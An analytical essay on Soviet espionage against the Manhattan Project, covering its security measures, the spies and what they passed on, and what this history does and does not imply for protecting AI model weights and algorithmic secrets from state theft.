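# Espionage against nuclear and advanced weapons programs as a precedent for AI secrecy

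## What weapons programs and AI developers have to protect

The Manhattan Project was the US-led wartime program, with British and Canadian participation, that built the first atomic bombs. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was kept off maps. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), families arrived there under code names and their contact with the outside world was closely monitored. Soviet intelligence still penetrated the project. The first Soviet atomic bomb, RDS-1, tested on 29 August 1949, followed the design of the Nagasaki bomb so closely that Fortune (2023) calls it a replica. Since then, governments have accused one another of stealing warhead designs and aircraft data, and allies have spied on allies.

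Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often conclude from this history that private companies cannot expect to keep their secrets from a determined state, since a wartime project under army control could not. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligent AI, points out that "even" the Manhattan Project leaked. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the wider comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is now ubiquitous in government rhetoric and policy debate. One of Gibbons's examples is the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

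A bomb program has several parts, and most of the Manhattan Project's cost went to things other than information. The inference from weapons espionage to AI secrecy overlooks this because it treats all secrets as alike.

### The parts of a bomb program

An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms in a chain reaction. Its fuel is fissile material, either uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and producing that material is the largest part of the work. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants and much labor. Plutonium forms in uranium inside a nuclear reactor. Extracting it chemically is easier than separating uranium-235, but still requires a large chemical plant.

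A weapon's design must bring the fissile material together fast enough that it explodes instead of fizzling. The Americans had a fairly simple method for uranium-235. Plutonium needed the much harder implosion design, which squeezes the core with explosives. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) doubts that the project could have finished the implosion design in time without the experts John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

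Engineering turns a design into metal parts and working factories. Testing shows whether the result explodes. The Americans tested an implosion device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima. Delivery means getting the weapon to a target. For this, the US Army Air Forces modified 46 B-29 bombers and trained a special bombing group. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* counts these costs separately from the rest of the project's.

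The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or around $30 billion in 2012 dollars. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein divides that spending into the following shares.

| Site or purpose | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 21% |
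| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 5% |
| Los Alamos (weapon design) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants (a backup for plutonium production) | 1% |

The plants that made fissile material took more than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money, while the Los Alamos laboratory took 4 percent. Labor followed the same pattern. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) finds a peak of 125,310 workers in the project's personnel records and estimates that about half a million people worked on it during the war. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand workers at any one time. Ord estimates that construction took about two-thirds of the project's working years.

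These proportions matter for espionage because a spy cannot steal a factory. Germany is the clearest case of knowledge without industry. Its physicists made mistakes, but Wellerstein judges that their understanding was not too far from what a bomb required. They came nowhere near building one because Germany never moved from laboratory work to industrial production.

Budget shares, however, understate the value of ideas. Ord puts all the scientific work at only 8 percent of the cost, but even a government with unlimited money could not have hired many more first-rate physicists, because there were few of them and they were also in demand for other war projects. Stolen knowledge may therefore reduce a program's need for such scientists, its scarcest resource, even if it saves little money.

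### Five things a spy can take

Even the bare fact that something works is worth stealing. Ord compares an atomic program to an auction in which every bidder pays and only a successful one gets anything. A government that does not know whether a bomb is feasible, or whether it will take years or decades, has good reason to hold back. Proof of feasibility removes that reason, and the Soviet Union scaled up its program immediately after Hiroshima. It needed no spy to learn that the bomb worked, because the United States had revealed this by using it. Secrecy can also give this sort of fact away early. Soviet scientists had guessed that an American project existed when the names of prominent physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals.

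A general approach is worth more. The American, German and British programs each worked out independently that plutonium could fuel a bomb. The Soviet program learned it in 1943 from espionage in the United States. That same year, spies reported that the Americans and British were building reactors that ran on natural uranium. Soviet physicists had concluded that this was impossible because they had considered only one way of arranging the materials. Once they knew that others were doing it, which a spy could report in a single sentence, they found a workable arrangement almost at once.

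Detailed drawings and descriptions are bulkier but save more work. Two spies independently gave Moscow an account of the implosion design, and Soviet designers followed it for RDS-1. Physical samples let a laboratory measure a material directly instead of relying on a report. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in the Canadian part of the project, passed the Soviets 162 micrograms of uranium-235, roughly the weight of three grains of table salt. The sample was large enough for some measurements but too small to use as fuel.

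Finally, a state can acquire experienced people, who bring tacit knowledge, the know-how that is learned by practice and cannot be fully written down. George Koval, an American engineer, spied on the Manhattan Project for the Soviet Union and later moved there. He might have helped the Soviet bomb program considerably, but the authorities did not fully trust him and made limited use of what he knew.

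### Model weights, algorithmic secrets and computing power

AI developers have fewer things to protect than weapons programs do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, lists model weights and research ideas as the main sensitive information.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers during training until the system can generate humanlike text, and that they come to encode much of what the model has learned. RAND's 2024 study of how to secure weights lists only two other things a thief would need to run the model. One is the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. The other is computing power, which the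 study estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. By comparison, training GPT-4, a leading model of the time, had reportedly cost $78 million.

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up roughly 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. AI Frontiers notes that copying such files would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. A single server with eight of the newest chips can hold all of K3, but serving the public takes much more computing capacity. Moonshot ran out three days after the launch and had to stop taking new subscribers. A state that stole a model of this size could quickly put it to work for a group of hackers or weapons researchers. To spread the model through an economy, it would need data centers on the scale of the original developer's. Epoch AI's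 *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026.

Model weights have no good counterpart among what the atomic spies took. They are a finished product that the developer has already paid to produce, so the nearest nuclear equivalent would be a stock of fissile material. But nobody could have duplicated Oak Ridge's output by photographing it. The atomic spies stole knowledge, so their cases offer little direct evidence about the theft of a product that can be copied for almost nothing.

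Algorithmic secrets fit the precedent better. These are unpublished research ideas and training methods that make AI models better or cheaper to build. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes in this category new model designs, ways of preparing data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and methods for running it more cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months.

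Algorithmic secrets are hard to guard because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and employees' heads. Some are short, and the most valuable do not seem to be any longer than the rest. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer, the design used in most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, says that protecting algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than protecting model weights.

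A stolen idea takes longer to use than stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A thief who obtained the method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained afterward if it had the computing power, data and engineers to train any.

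A thief who learned which of an AI developer's methods worked might save a larger share of the cost than the Soviet Union could have saved on its factories. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only around a tenth of this went into the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other exploratory work, much of which a rival that already knew what worked could in principle skip. If so, companies behind the frontier, which can learn from the leaders, should spend a larger share of their computing budgets on final training. The comparison includes two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax at 23 percent and Z.ai at 12 percent. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai does not clearly do so.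 Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive, which seems right with three companies and wide margins of error.

### Getting in, using the haul and keeping the lead

Even if a determined state can steal AI companies' secrets, whether the theft matters depends on whether the state can absorb what it took and use it against competitors. It may do badly at both. In *From Exploitation to Innovation*, Lindsay and Cheung (2015) make a similar distinction in Chinese cyber espionage between acquiring foreign data, absorbing it into domestic institutions, and applying it against competitors. They argue that inefficiencies along the way can erode the value of what was stolen. At the time, they saw reasons to doubt that China's very successful hacking was giving it a meaningful strategic advantage.

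The Manhattan Project is strong evidence that a state can sometimes infiltrate a secret program, even when the defender takes secrecy seriously. It is weaker evidence about what a defender could achieve by accepting greater sacrifices. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that closing every avenue of espionage could take years of extreme focus and deprive a country of the foreign talent on which its leading AI companies rely.

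A state may fail to use the information it obtains, and several examples from atomic history involved no theft. Britain sent the Americans the MAUD report, its up-to-date study of how to build a bomb, but Lyman Briggs, who ran the American effort at the time, filed it away without showing it to the scientists. The findings reached people who would act on them only after a visit from Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program. In 1940, Soviet physicists published their correct measurement of graphite as a reactor material in an American journal. German scientists, who had measured it wrongly, never noticed their error and had to depend on scarce heavy water instead. Ord, who recounts both episodes, also notes that the Soviets overlooked a useful American paper for three years, until their spies had told them why the subject mattered.

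Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long an AI idea remains valuable to those who have it. An idea can lose its value because something better replaces it or because other people discover it too. Some ideas give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years. Atomic bomb designs in the 1940s were less vulnerable to obsolescence, since a copy of the 1945 weapon was still formidable in 1949, but independent discovery was a real prospect. The usual measure of what a thief gained is therefore time saved, which is how much sooner the thief succeeded with stolen knowledge than it would have alone. Nobody can observe when the thief would have succeeded alone, so every figure for time saved is partly a guess.

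## How Manhattan Project security worked and why it missed the Soviet spies

In early 1942, the leaders of the American atomic program decided to hand it over to the Army, partly because they thought the Army could best enforce secrecy in wartime. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history from the National Counterintelligence Center, lists their security aims: to keep Germany and Japan from learning that the Allies were interested in atomic weapons, to avoid giving Germany extra reason to speed up its own work or to spy on and sabotage the American program, and to make the weapon a surprise if it worked. These aims did not mention the Soviet Union, an ally, though project leaders assumed that it too would find out eventually.

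General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took command of the project in September 1942, recalled "great carelessness" about security before his time (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965). John Lansdale, an Army intelligence officer who later ran security for Groves, had spent some time in Berkeley, California, where the university's Radiation Laboratory did atomic research. People there told him a great deal, even though he did not say who he was.

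### The measures and the threats they addressed

Isolation protected Los Alamos mainly against outsiders, including reporters. The Army ran the site, a barbed wire fence separated the laboratories from the housing, and security officers tried to keep all mention of it out of the newspapers. The factories were harder to hide. When the chemical company Du Pont sought housing for thousands of workers at Hanford in 1943, local resentment and rumor drew so much attention that Army officers gave talks to service clubs to calm people. Other research went on at universities in Chicago, New York and Berkeley, where isolation was impossible.

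Compartmentalization, which gave workers only the information they needed for their tasks, limited what any one spy or talkative employee could give away. Groves called it "the very heart of security." Army rules put workers into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Project staff divided up factory blueprints so that nobody saw much of the whole, and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers to disguise the orders' purpose.

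The project applied the same principle between sites by limiting visits and correspondence. Under an agreement of June 1943, only named people could exchange information between Los Alamos and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on plutonium production. They could not share information about production reactors, weapons or schedules. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, or a designated group leader visited Chicago.

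Many scientists thought these rules slowed the project. Leo Szilard, a physicist in Chicago, told Congress after the war that without compartmentalization the Americans could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. Another physicist, Edward Condon, left Los Alamos after a month, saying that the policy hampered people's work. Groves believed it made people more efficient by keeping them on their own jobs. Szilard's figure is impossible to check, and he was one of the policy's fiercest critics. James Franck is more persuasive, because he conceded that the Army had needed to be strict and still spoke of a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

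Background checks were meant to keep enemy agents and disloyal Americans from being hired. Every employee needed a clearance, and investigators looked harder at scientists and technicians who had recently come from abroad, especially from countries under Axis control.

Censorship was meant to prevent accidental publicity. From late 1943, censors at Los Alamos read the mail, partly to keep news of the site from reaching the press. Others checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for anything that might help an enemy agent identify the project. In June 1943, the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of substances that included uranium and plutonium. Groves had feared that such a request might do more harm than good, and it did show every editor in the country which words were sensitive. Compliance was voluntary and imperfect. Later that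 year, several Tennessee newspapers reported that a plant in the state was secretly making a weapon that might end the war.

Surveillance was the measure aimed most directly at spies and saboteurs. In 1943, as suspected cases increased, Groves placed undercover agents in offices, laboratories and plants. Surveillance squads followed suspects with telephoto lenses and hidden recorders. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) describes one agent who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. Bodyguards accompanied Oppenheimer and three other leading scientists almost continuously. An Army investigator who distrusted Oppenheimer had proposed that the guards also watch him.

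The project used code names and cover stories to limit gossip, calling Los Alamos "Site Y" and plutonium "94." Most workers did not know what their factory made, and officials at one of the uranium plants gave workers there a plausible but false account of the process and the product.

### What the security staff recorded

The Army's internal history of the project, fully declassified in 2014, contains the official statistics. The Federation of American Scientists post *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reproduces them.

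| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Classified information reaching unauthorized people | over 1,500 |
| General investigations of subversion | over 1,000 |
| Suspected sabotage | about 200 |
| Suspected espionage | about 100 |

Most of the 1,500 leaks seem to have been accidents. In 1943, for example, Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons contrasting the energy in uranium-235 with the greater power of God. Agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. Investigators never established a case of enemy sabotage. Somebody drove nails into power cables at a uranium plant, but the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

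Some of the espionage cases were real and involved the Soviet Union. In early 1943, counterintelligence agents learned that workers at the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to local Communists, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted them where possible and kept them under observation in harmless posts. Agents later stopped another Berkeley scientist who had met Soviet consular officials. In April 1944, the FBI identified a Soviet agent who had recruited sources at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago.

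These successes made officials overconfident. They wrote in the internal history, in 1944 according to Aftergood, that prompt action in each espionage case had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information." The claim was doubtful even for the cases they knew about, since the agent in Chicago had already sent considerable technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York when the FBI found him. *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, a New York Times report reposted by Batvinis (2014), dates the Army's secret report on the project's security to December 1945. If that report is the same document as the internal history, officials still believed the claim after the war had ended.

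Groves's security forces listened to phone lines and read mail at Los Alamos but caught no spies there, according to Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015), which calls their efforts "security theater." The phrase fits this surveillance better than it fits compartmentalization. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian programs, but that only a few hundred could have given the Soviets sweeping information of vital importance. Compartmentalization was part of the reason, along with the technical education needed to understand the main secrets. The security staff did not concentrate on those few hundred people.

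### Why the spies got through

The priority given to Germany and Japan helps explain why security missed the Soviet spies. Because the project's existence was secret, even a janitor could have given something away, and security officers had to worry about everyone. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy argued that this left them spread too thin to properly screen the few people who could help the Soviet Union most. Groves recalled choosing close to 200 men for his counterintelligence force, or about one for every 600 workers at the project's peak.

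Groves also wanted to keep the project secret from Congress. It drew its money from general Army funds until early 1944, when its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year. They then told a handful of congressional leaders, who got the money approved without explaining it to their colleagues. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on Wellerstein's later work, says Groves feared that Congress would cut off the money or subject the project's leaders to hostile investigations after the war. It suggests that hiding the project from politicians may have diverted effort from stopping Soviet spies. This is possible, but the known dealings with Congress mostly occupied senior officials, not the agents who investigated employees. The need to keep every worker quiet seems a stronger explanation for why security missed the spies.

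Leak investigators were also looking for the wrong behavior. They looked for loose talk, which exposes careless people, but the spies were careful. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission and the most damaging of the spies, was known for scrupulously obeying security rules. He also avoided talking about politics, but not so completely that anyone noticed. The spies whom agents did catch in Berkeley had dealt with local Communists or Soviet consular officials. The Los Alamos spies used couriers, so they did not have to meet Soviet officials who might be under watch.

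Divided responsibility made matters worse. The Army handled security for its own civilian workers, and the FBI had no role in investigating the project's personnel until 1947. The National Counterintelligence Center's *German Espionage Ring Captured* describes "uncertainty and friction" between the wartime agencies over who should investigate what, especially on the West Coast. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls the FBI and Army intelligence mutually hostile.

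The Army also broke up its own central counterintelligence organization at the end of 1943. Groves complained that if a suspect moved from New York to Baltimore, the Baltimore office would now know nothing about him. He blamed Eleanor Roosevelt for the change, based on hearsay. The official explanation was that the Army wanted to save effort at home and expand its work overseas. Groves responded by bringing Lansdale's unit into the project, which gave him a central force of his own. It is hard to show that rivalry between agencies caused the Americans to miss any particular spy at Los Alamos. The FBI's exclusion from background checks probably mattered more.

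The Manhattan Project admitted British scientists on their government's word. The Quebec Agreement of 1943, which set the terms of atomic collaboration among the United States, Britain and Canada, did not cover methods of security clearance. Britain gave written assurances that Fuchs and Alan Nunn May were loyal, and the Americans did not ask for the evidence because Britain was a sovereign nation. The British government had known since 1941 that German police reports named Fuchs as a Communist. It could not check a charge that came from the Gestapo, and nobody could properly investigate a man who had spent most of his life in what was now enemy territory.

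Once admitted, Fuchs met few internal barriers. He was one of three British scientists with complete access to Columbia University's work on a method of separating uranium-235. Oppenheimer later wrote that the British mission at Los Alamos had access to all information and all reports, even in areas where it did no work. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division and was Fuchs's superior, said Fuchs "knew everything we did." Senior scientists at Los Alamos faced nothing like the strict rules between Los Alamos and Chicago.

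But better British vetting would not have kept the other spies out. David Greenglass, an American machinist and Army sergeant, had joined the Young Communist League at 16 and was still assigned to Los Alamos, where he learned much more than his job required. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, was a communist who had been a labor organizer in college.

Even when the Army knew about someone's politics, it sometimes decided it needed that person anyway. Many of the best scientists sympathized with the Soviet Union, and the project was short of trained people. Oppenheimer is the best-documented case. He had given money to Communist-supported causes, and his wife and brother had been Communists. In June 1943, the Army investigator Boris Pash reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Pash suggested replacing him or training a possible successor, but preferred to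 have him warned in person that the government knew about his past. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, from the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's clearance, Groves said his security officers had reported they "could not and would not clear him." Groves overruled them in July 1943, calling Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project."

That decision turned out well for the project. Los Alamos produced working bombs under Oppenheimer, and in August 1943 he reported a suspected leak at Berkeley, though he refused to name the friend involved until Groves ordered him to. But a rule that lets usefulness outweigh doubt applies most often to the people who know the most, so its mistakes are likely to do serious damage.

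### Groves's defense

When Congress questioned Groves about atomic spying after the war, he argued that project security had focused on preventing leaks and indiscretions, not on rooting out disloyalty. He had been told to finish the bomb as soon as possible, and he later wrote that all security decisions had to serve that goal because "speed of accomplishment was paramount." Wellerstein adds that well-informed generals such as Groves wanted secrecy to make the bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to build, and did not expect it to deny them the bomb forever. Someone with that aim could tolerate some spying.

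The defense is reasonable about speed but less convincing about disloyalty. Groves's staff did look for disloyal people, carrying out more than 1,000 investigations of subversion and putting undercover agents in laboratories. Groves also later said that he had seen the Soviet Union as a future enemy almost from the start. He could fairly claim to have weighed the risk with Oppenheimer, since he read the original evidence himself, but not with Fuchs, because the Americans never asked Britain for the evidence.

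### How strict was "wartime-grade security"?

The Manhattan Project had stricter security than most peacetime programs in some respects. The Army could open mail and draft a suspect into a remote posting, and editors kept quiet at the government's request. According to the project's internal history, workers guarded what they knew more out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front than out of fear of punishment.

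The war also made security worse. The project had to hire tens of thousands of people before anyone could investigate them thoroughly, and it depended on foreign scientists whom it could not vet. The Soviet Union, which was stealing the project's secrets, was an ally with a large official staff in the United States. Physical controls had gaps too. Sanford Simons, a scientist who was not a spy, took a small sample of plutonium from Los Alamos as a souvenir.

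The peacetime program was stricter in some ways. The FBI took over the investigation of atomic workers in 1947. Groves read the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to mean that officials could no longer consider how useful a person was when deciding on a clearance, and he testified in 1954 that on this reading he would not clear Oppenheimer again. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported in 1951 that it knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States since the middle of 1946. Like the Army's wartime claim, this statement could cover only the spying that investigators had noticed.

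## Who the atomic spies were, what they passed on and how they were found

In 1951, almost two years after the first Soviet test, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could name only three people with access to atomic secrets who had definitely given them to the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, Alan Nunn May and David Greenglass. It added Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist in the Canadian program who had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, and assumed that the Soviets now knew everything he knew. The committee missed at least five other spies: Theodore Hall and Oscar Seborer, who had both worked at Los Alamos; George Koval, who had worked at Oak Ridge; and John Cairncross and Melita Norwood in Britain.

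### From Fuchs to Moscow

Fuchs offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941 and soon began passing on British atomic research, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history. He worked at first for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. When Britain sent him to New York at the end of 1943, the GRU handed him over to the rival civilian service, later called the KGB, with instructions for a first meeting. The historian John Earl Haynes describes the handover in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, recorded in 2017. Fuchs was to carry a book and a tennis ball, and his contact was to wear gloves and hold a third. According to Haynes, KGB officers complained among themselves that they could not think of a dumber way to avoid attention.

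In February 1944, Fuchs met Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist who had spent years collecting industrial secrets for the Soviets. Gold was an inconspicuous man whose job as a courier was to keep weapons scientists and Soviet officials apart. Until 1944 he reported to Semen Semenov, an employee of Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, and then to Anatoli Yakovlev, nominally a Soviet vice consul. The Soviet intelligence station in New York reported to Moscow, partly by enciphered cable.

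Gold and Fuchs easily lost contact. Gold had too many sources and missed some meetings. Then, in August 1944, Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, where he knew nobody to contact, and the KGB had no idea where he had gone. They regained contact only when Fuchs visited his sister. After that, Gold traveled to New Mexico. Distillations' *Harry Gold* (2019) describes an evening in September 1945 when Fuchs picked him up by car at a church in Santa Fe and they talked in the mountains above the town.

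Gold brought back packets of papers as well as what Fuchs told him. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that Fuchs had supplied extensive written figures on the weapons work at Los Alamos and on gaseous diffusion, the separation method he had worked on at Columbia University. The gaseous diffusion figures deserve more attention than they get, because that method proved far better than the other two the Americans tried. They had built three separation plants, each using a different process, because they could not tell which would work best. Fuchs also knew the early American thinking about the hydrogen bomb, and he went on spying after he returned to Britain in 1946.

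An often-repeated estimate is that the atomic spies gave the Soviets about 10,000 pages in total. The figure is hard to trace and should carry little weight, since a page from a routine progress report counts the same as a page describing the implosion design.

### Rank and access

Alan Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, says in *Oscar Seborer* (2020) that Fuchs was much more valuable than the other spies because of the job he held. Compartmentalization at Los Alamos restricted technicians much more tightly than the scientific staff, and Fuchs, as a senior theorist, could attend meetings across divisions. He had also helped design the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, so he was one of the very few senior researchers who understood both how to make the fuel and how to make the weapon.

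Hall was a physics prodigy who had graduated from Harvard at 18. He worked on the plutonium bomb as a junior scientist and passed on less information than Fuchs, in less detail.

Greenglass, a machinist, gave the Soviets sketches of the Nagasaki-type bomb, but the way they treated him suggests that they soon learned his limits. A Soviet official in New York asked him for a formula concerning the bomb's explosives, and he could not provide it. Gold collected papers from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip and proposed to see both again on the next, but his superior told him that Greenglass was not worth the trouble. When the war ended, the Soviets urged Greenglass to become a scientist and, according to OSTI, offered to pay his tuition at the University of Chicago, which rejected him.

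The dispute over Seborer tests Carr's argument. Seborer had studied electrical engineering before the Army sent him to Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, to Los Alamos, where his group worked on the bomb's firing circuits. In January 2020, the New York Times reported that he had probably known more than the other three Los Alamos spies and had played a crucial part in helping the Soviet Union copy the bomb quickly. *Fourth Spy at Los Alamos Knew A-Bomb's Inner Secrets*, RallyPoint's repost of that article, shows that the claim rested on ten pages of documents from 1956, mostly letters about an FBI investigation.

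Carr went through the same letters and found much less in them. The laboratory official who answered the FBI's questions did not remember Seborer or know what he had been able to see. The official did agree that someone with a little nuclear physics could have worked out the basic principle of implosion, which is far less than the design, from material in the division where Seborer worked after the war. Carr thinks that Seborer understood a few electronic components, knew nothing about producing plutonium or enriching uranium, and was worth about as much to the Soviets as Greenglass. On this view, Seborer, the fourth spy discovered at Los Alamos, added little to the damage done by the other three.

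Carr is right that the letters do not support the newspaper's claim. His own estimate also has a weakness, because he infers what Seborer knew mostly from what the rules allowed. Greenglass, who held the same rank in the same division, testified that he learned far more than his duties required. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, the paper that identified Seborer, conclude only that he provided "something." They cite a 1947 KGB message that his group had done hardly any spying, but also a statement by Isidore Needleman, the lawyer who passed on Seborer's material, that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb." Klehr and Haynes take the medal that the Soviet Union gave Seborer in 1964 as a sign that his contribution mattered, while Carr says the medal was fairly common.

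Outside Los Alamos, a spy's rank is a poorer guide to the value of what he passed on. Nunn May was a senior physicist who became notorious for handing over samples of uranium. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought his written report had probably helped the Soviets more, because he had visited the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago three times and understood problems that engineers had overcome in building the Hanford reactors. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) judges that Soviet spying in Canada revealed nothing of direct relevance to weapons design. Both assessments can be true, because information about building reactors could help the Soviets without showing them how to design a bomb.

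Koval was an American whose family had emigrated to the Soviet Union in the 1930s. He took an engineering degree in Moscow, and the GRU sent him back to the United States as a spy. The Army then drafted him, noticed his technical ability and assigned him to the Manhattan Project, which Haynes attributes to sheer luck. He worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later in Ohio. Most of what he sent is unknown because far less has come out of the GRU's archives than the KGB's.

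Neither Cairncross nor Norwood was a scientist. Cairncross was private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister with access to British discussions of the bomb, and he was probably the source of the first word to reach Moscow, in September 1941. He always maintained that his information was "relatively innocuous." According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, KGB files made public in the late 1990s credit him with supplying highly secret papers on how Britain was organizing its atomic work. Norwood was a secretary to a director of the British project and went on spying into the 1970s. The writer Sarah Pruitt finds it unclear how much her material helped. Carr's distinction works well for laboratory staff, but a private secretary can see whatever papers cross a senior official's desk, so breadth of access seems to have mattered more than rank.

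### Why a second account was worth having

Fuchs and Hall each described the implosion design, and neither knew that the other was spying. An intelligence service with a single source cannot easily tell whether he is accurate, exaggerating, or being used by the other side to pass on false information. Two sources who agree remove much of this doubt if they are independent. Fuchs and Hall had different jobs, and Hall used his own couriers, first a former college roommate and later Lona Cohen. So a mistake by one man was unlikely to appear in the other's account, and the Americans could have planted a false design only by controlling both.

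Greenglass was a third source, reporting from the workshop. Haynes calls the combination of a senior scientist (Fuchs), a junior scientist (Hall) and a practical machinist (Greenglass) "ideal" for the Soviets. These three were an exception to the rule that extra spies added little. Much of what Hall reported was already in Fuchs's papers, which made it valuable as confirmation, though Soviet scientists still repeated the work themselves.

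### The Rosenberg network

Julius Rosenberg was an electrical engineer in New York who never worked for the Manhattan Project. He ran a large industrial and military espionage network, mostly of other young engineers with Communist sympathies. The KGB told him about the atomic project and asked him to look for sources.

Rosenberg found two sources in the atomic bomb project. One was Russell McNutt, a civil engineer he knew from his student days, who took a job with Kellex, the company designing the gaseous diffusion plant. The KGB wanted McNutt to accept a transfer to Oak Ridge. He declined because he had a family and had put money into a summer resort in upstate New York, and the KGB could not make him go.

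The other source was Greenglass, the brother of Rosenberg's wife, Ethel. The Army happened to post him to Los Alamos. Rosenberg could not go to New Mexico because Army counterintelligence had identified him as a Communist, and he had lost a job over it. The Rosenbergs therefore recruited Greenglass's wife, Ruth, who could visit her husband without arousing suspicion. Greenglass did not know he was working on an atomic bomb until Ruth told him, and she had heard it from the Rosenbergs.

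The KGB did badly when it chose its own targets. Early in the war, Moscow sent its New York station the names of leading American atomic scientists to cultivate, but the station failed to win over any of them. The KGB also pursued Oppenheimer for years without success. Its wartime sources at Los Alamos had volunteered or been brought in by friends and relatives after the Army or the British government had given them access.

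### Why they spied

Most of the spies were convinced Communists, partly because of a Soviet decision. In the 1930s, the KGB had generally avoided using American Communists as sources, since the FBI would look at them first. Stalin's purges then removed most of its experienced officers in the United States. According to Haynes, only one remained by early 1941. Building a new network properly would have taken four or five years, and with the German army near Moscow, Stalin would not wait. The KGB turned to the American Communist Party for sources willing to start at once.

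Fuchs had been a Communist student in Germany as the Nazis rose to power. In his confession, he said he kept his friendships and his politics in separate mental compartments, a "controlled schizophrenia" that let him like his colleagues while deceiving them.

As an old man, Hall gave a more strategic reason for spying, saying he had worried that an American monopoly on the bomb would upset the balance of power. Wellerstein is suspicious of this explanation because it was easier to give in 1997 than in 1944, and he thinks the vanity of a very clever 19-year-old also played a part. Hall's fear of a monopoly may have been sincere, but the evidence for it comes mostly from what he said half a century later.

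Others could tell themselves that they were only helping an ally. Nunn May's case shows traces of this reasoning, along with the idea that scientists ought to share their results. Fortune calls the ally defense misguided and notes that when a friend made the same argument to Oppenheimer, Oppenheimer replied that it would still be treason.

Family ties mattered for Greenglass and Seborer. A KGB file describes Seborer's group as three brothers and a fourth member, probably a woman. Klehr and Haynes think she was the wife of one of the brothers.

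Money was the least important motive. Greenglass took $850 in total for his spying, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought he was the only one who might really have been motivated by payment. Nunn May took $500. Soviet officers pressed small sums on their agents because those who accepted money were easier to blackmail. Gold would accept very little and was not especially radical. Wellerstein, drawing on a biography of Gold, describes him as a man desperate for approval who risked his life for the Soviets because they encouraged him.

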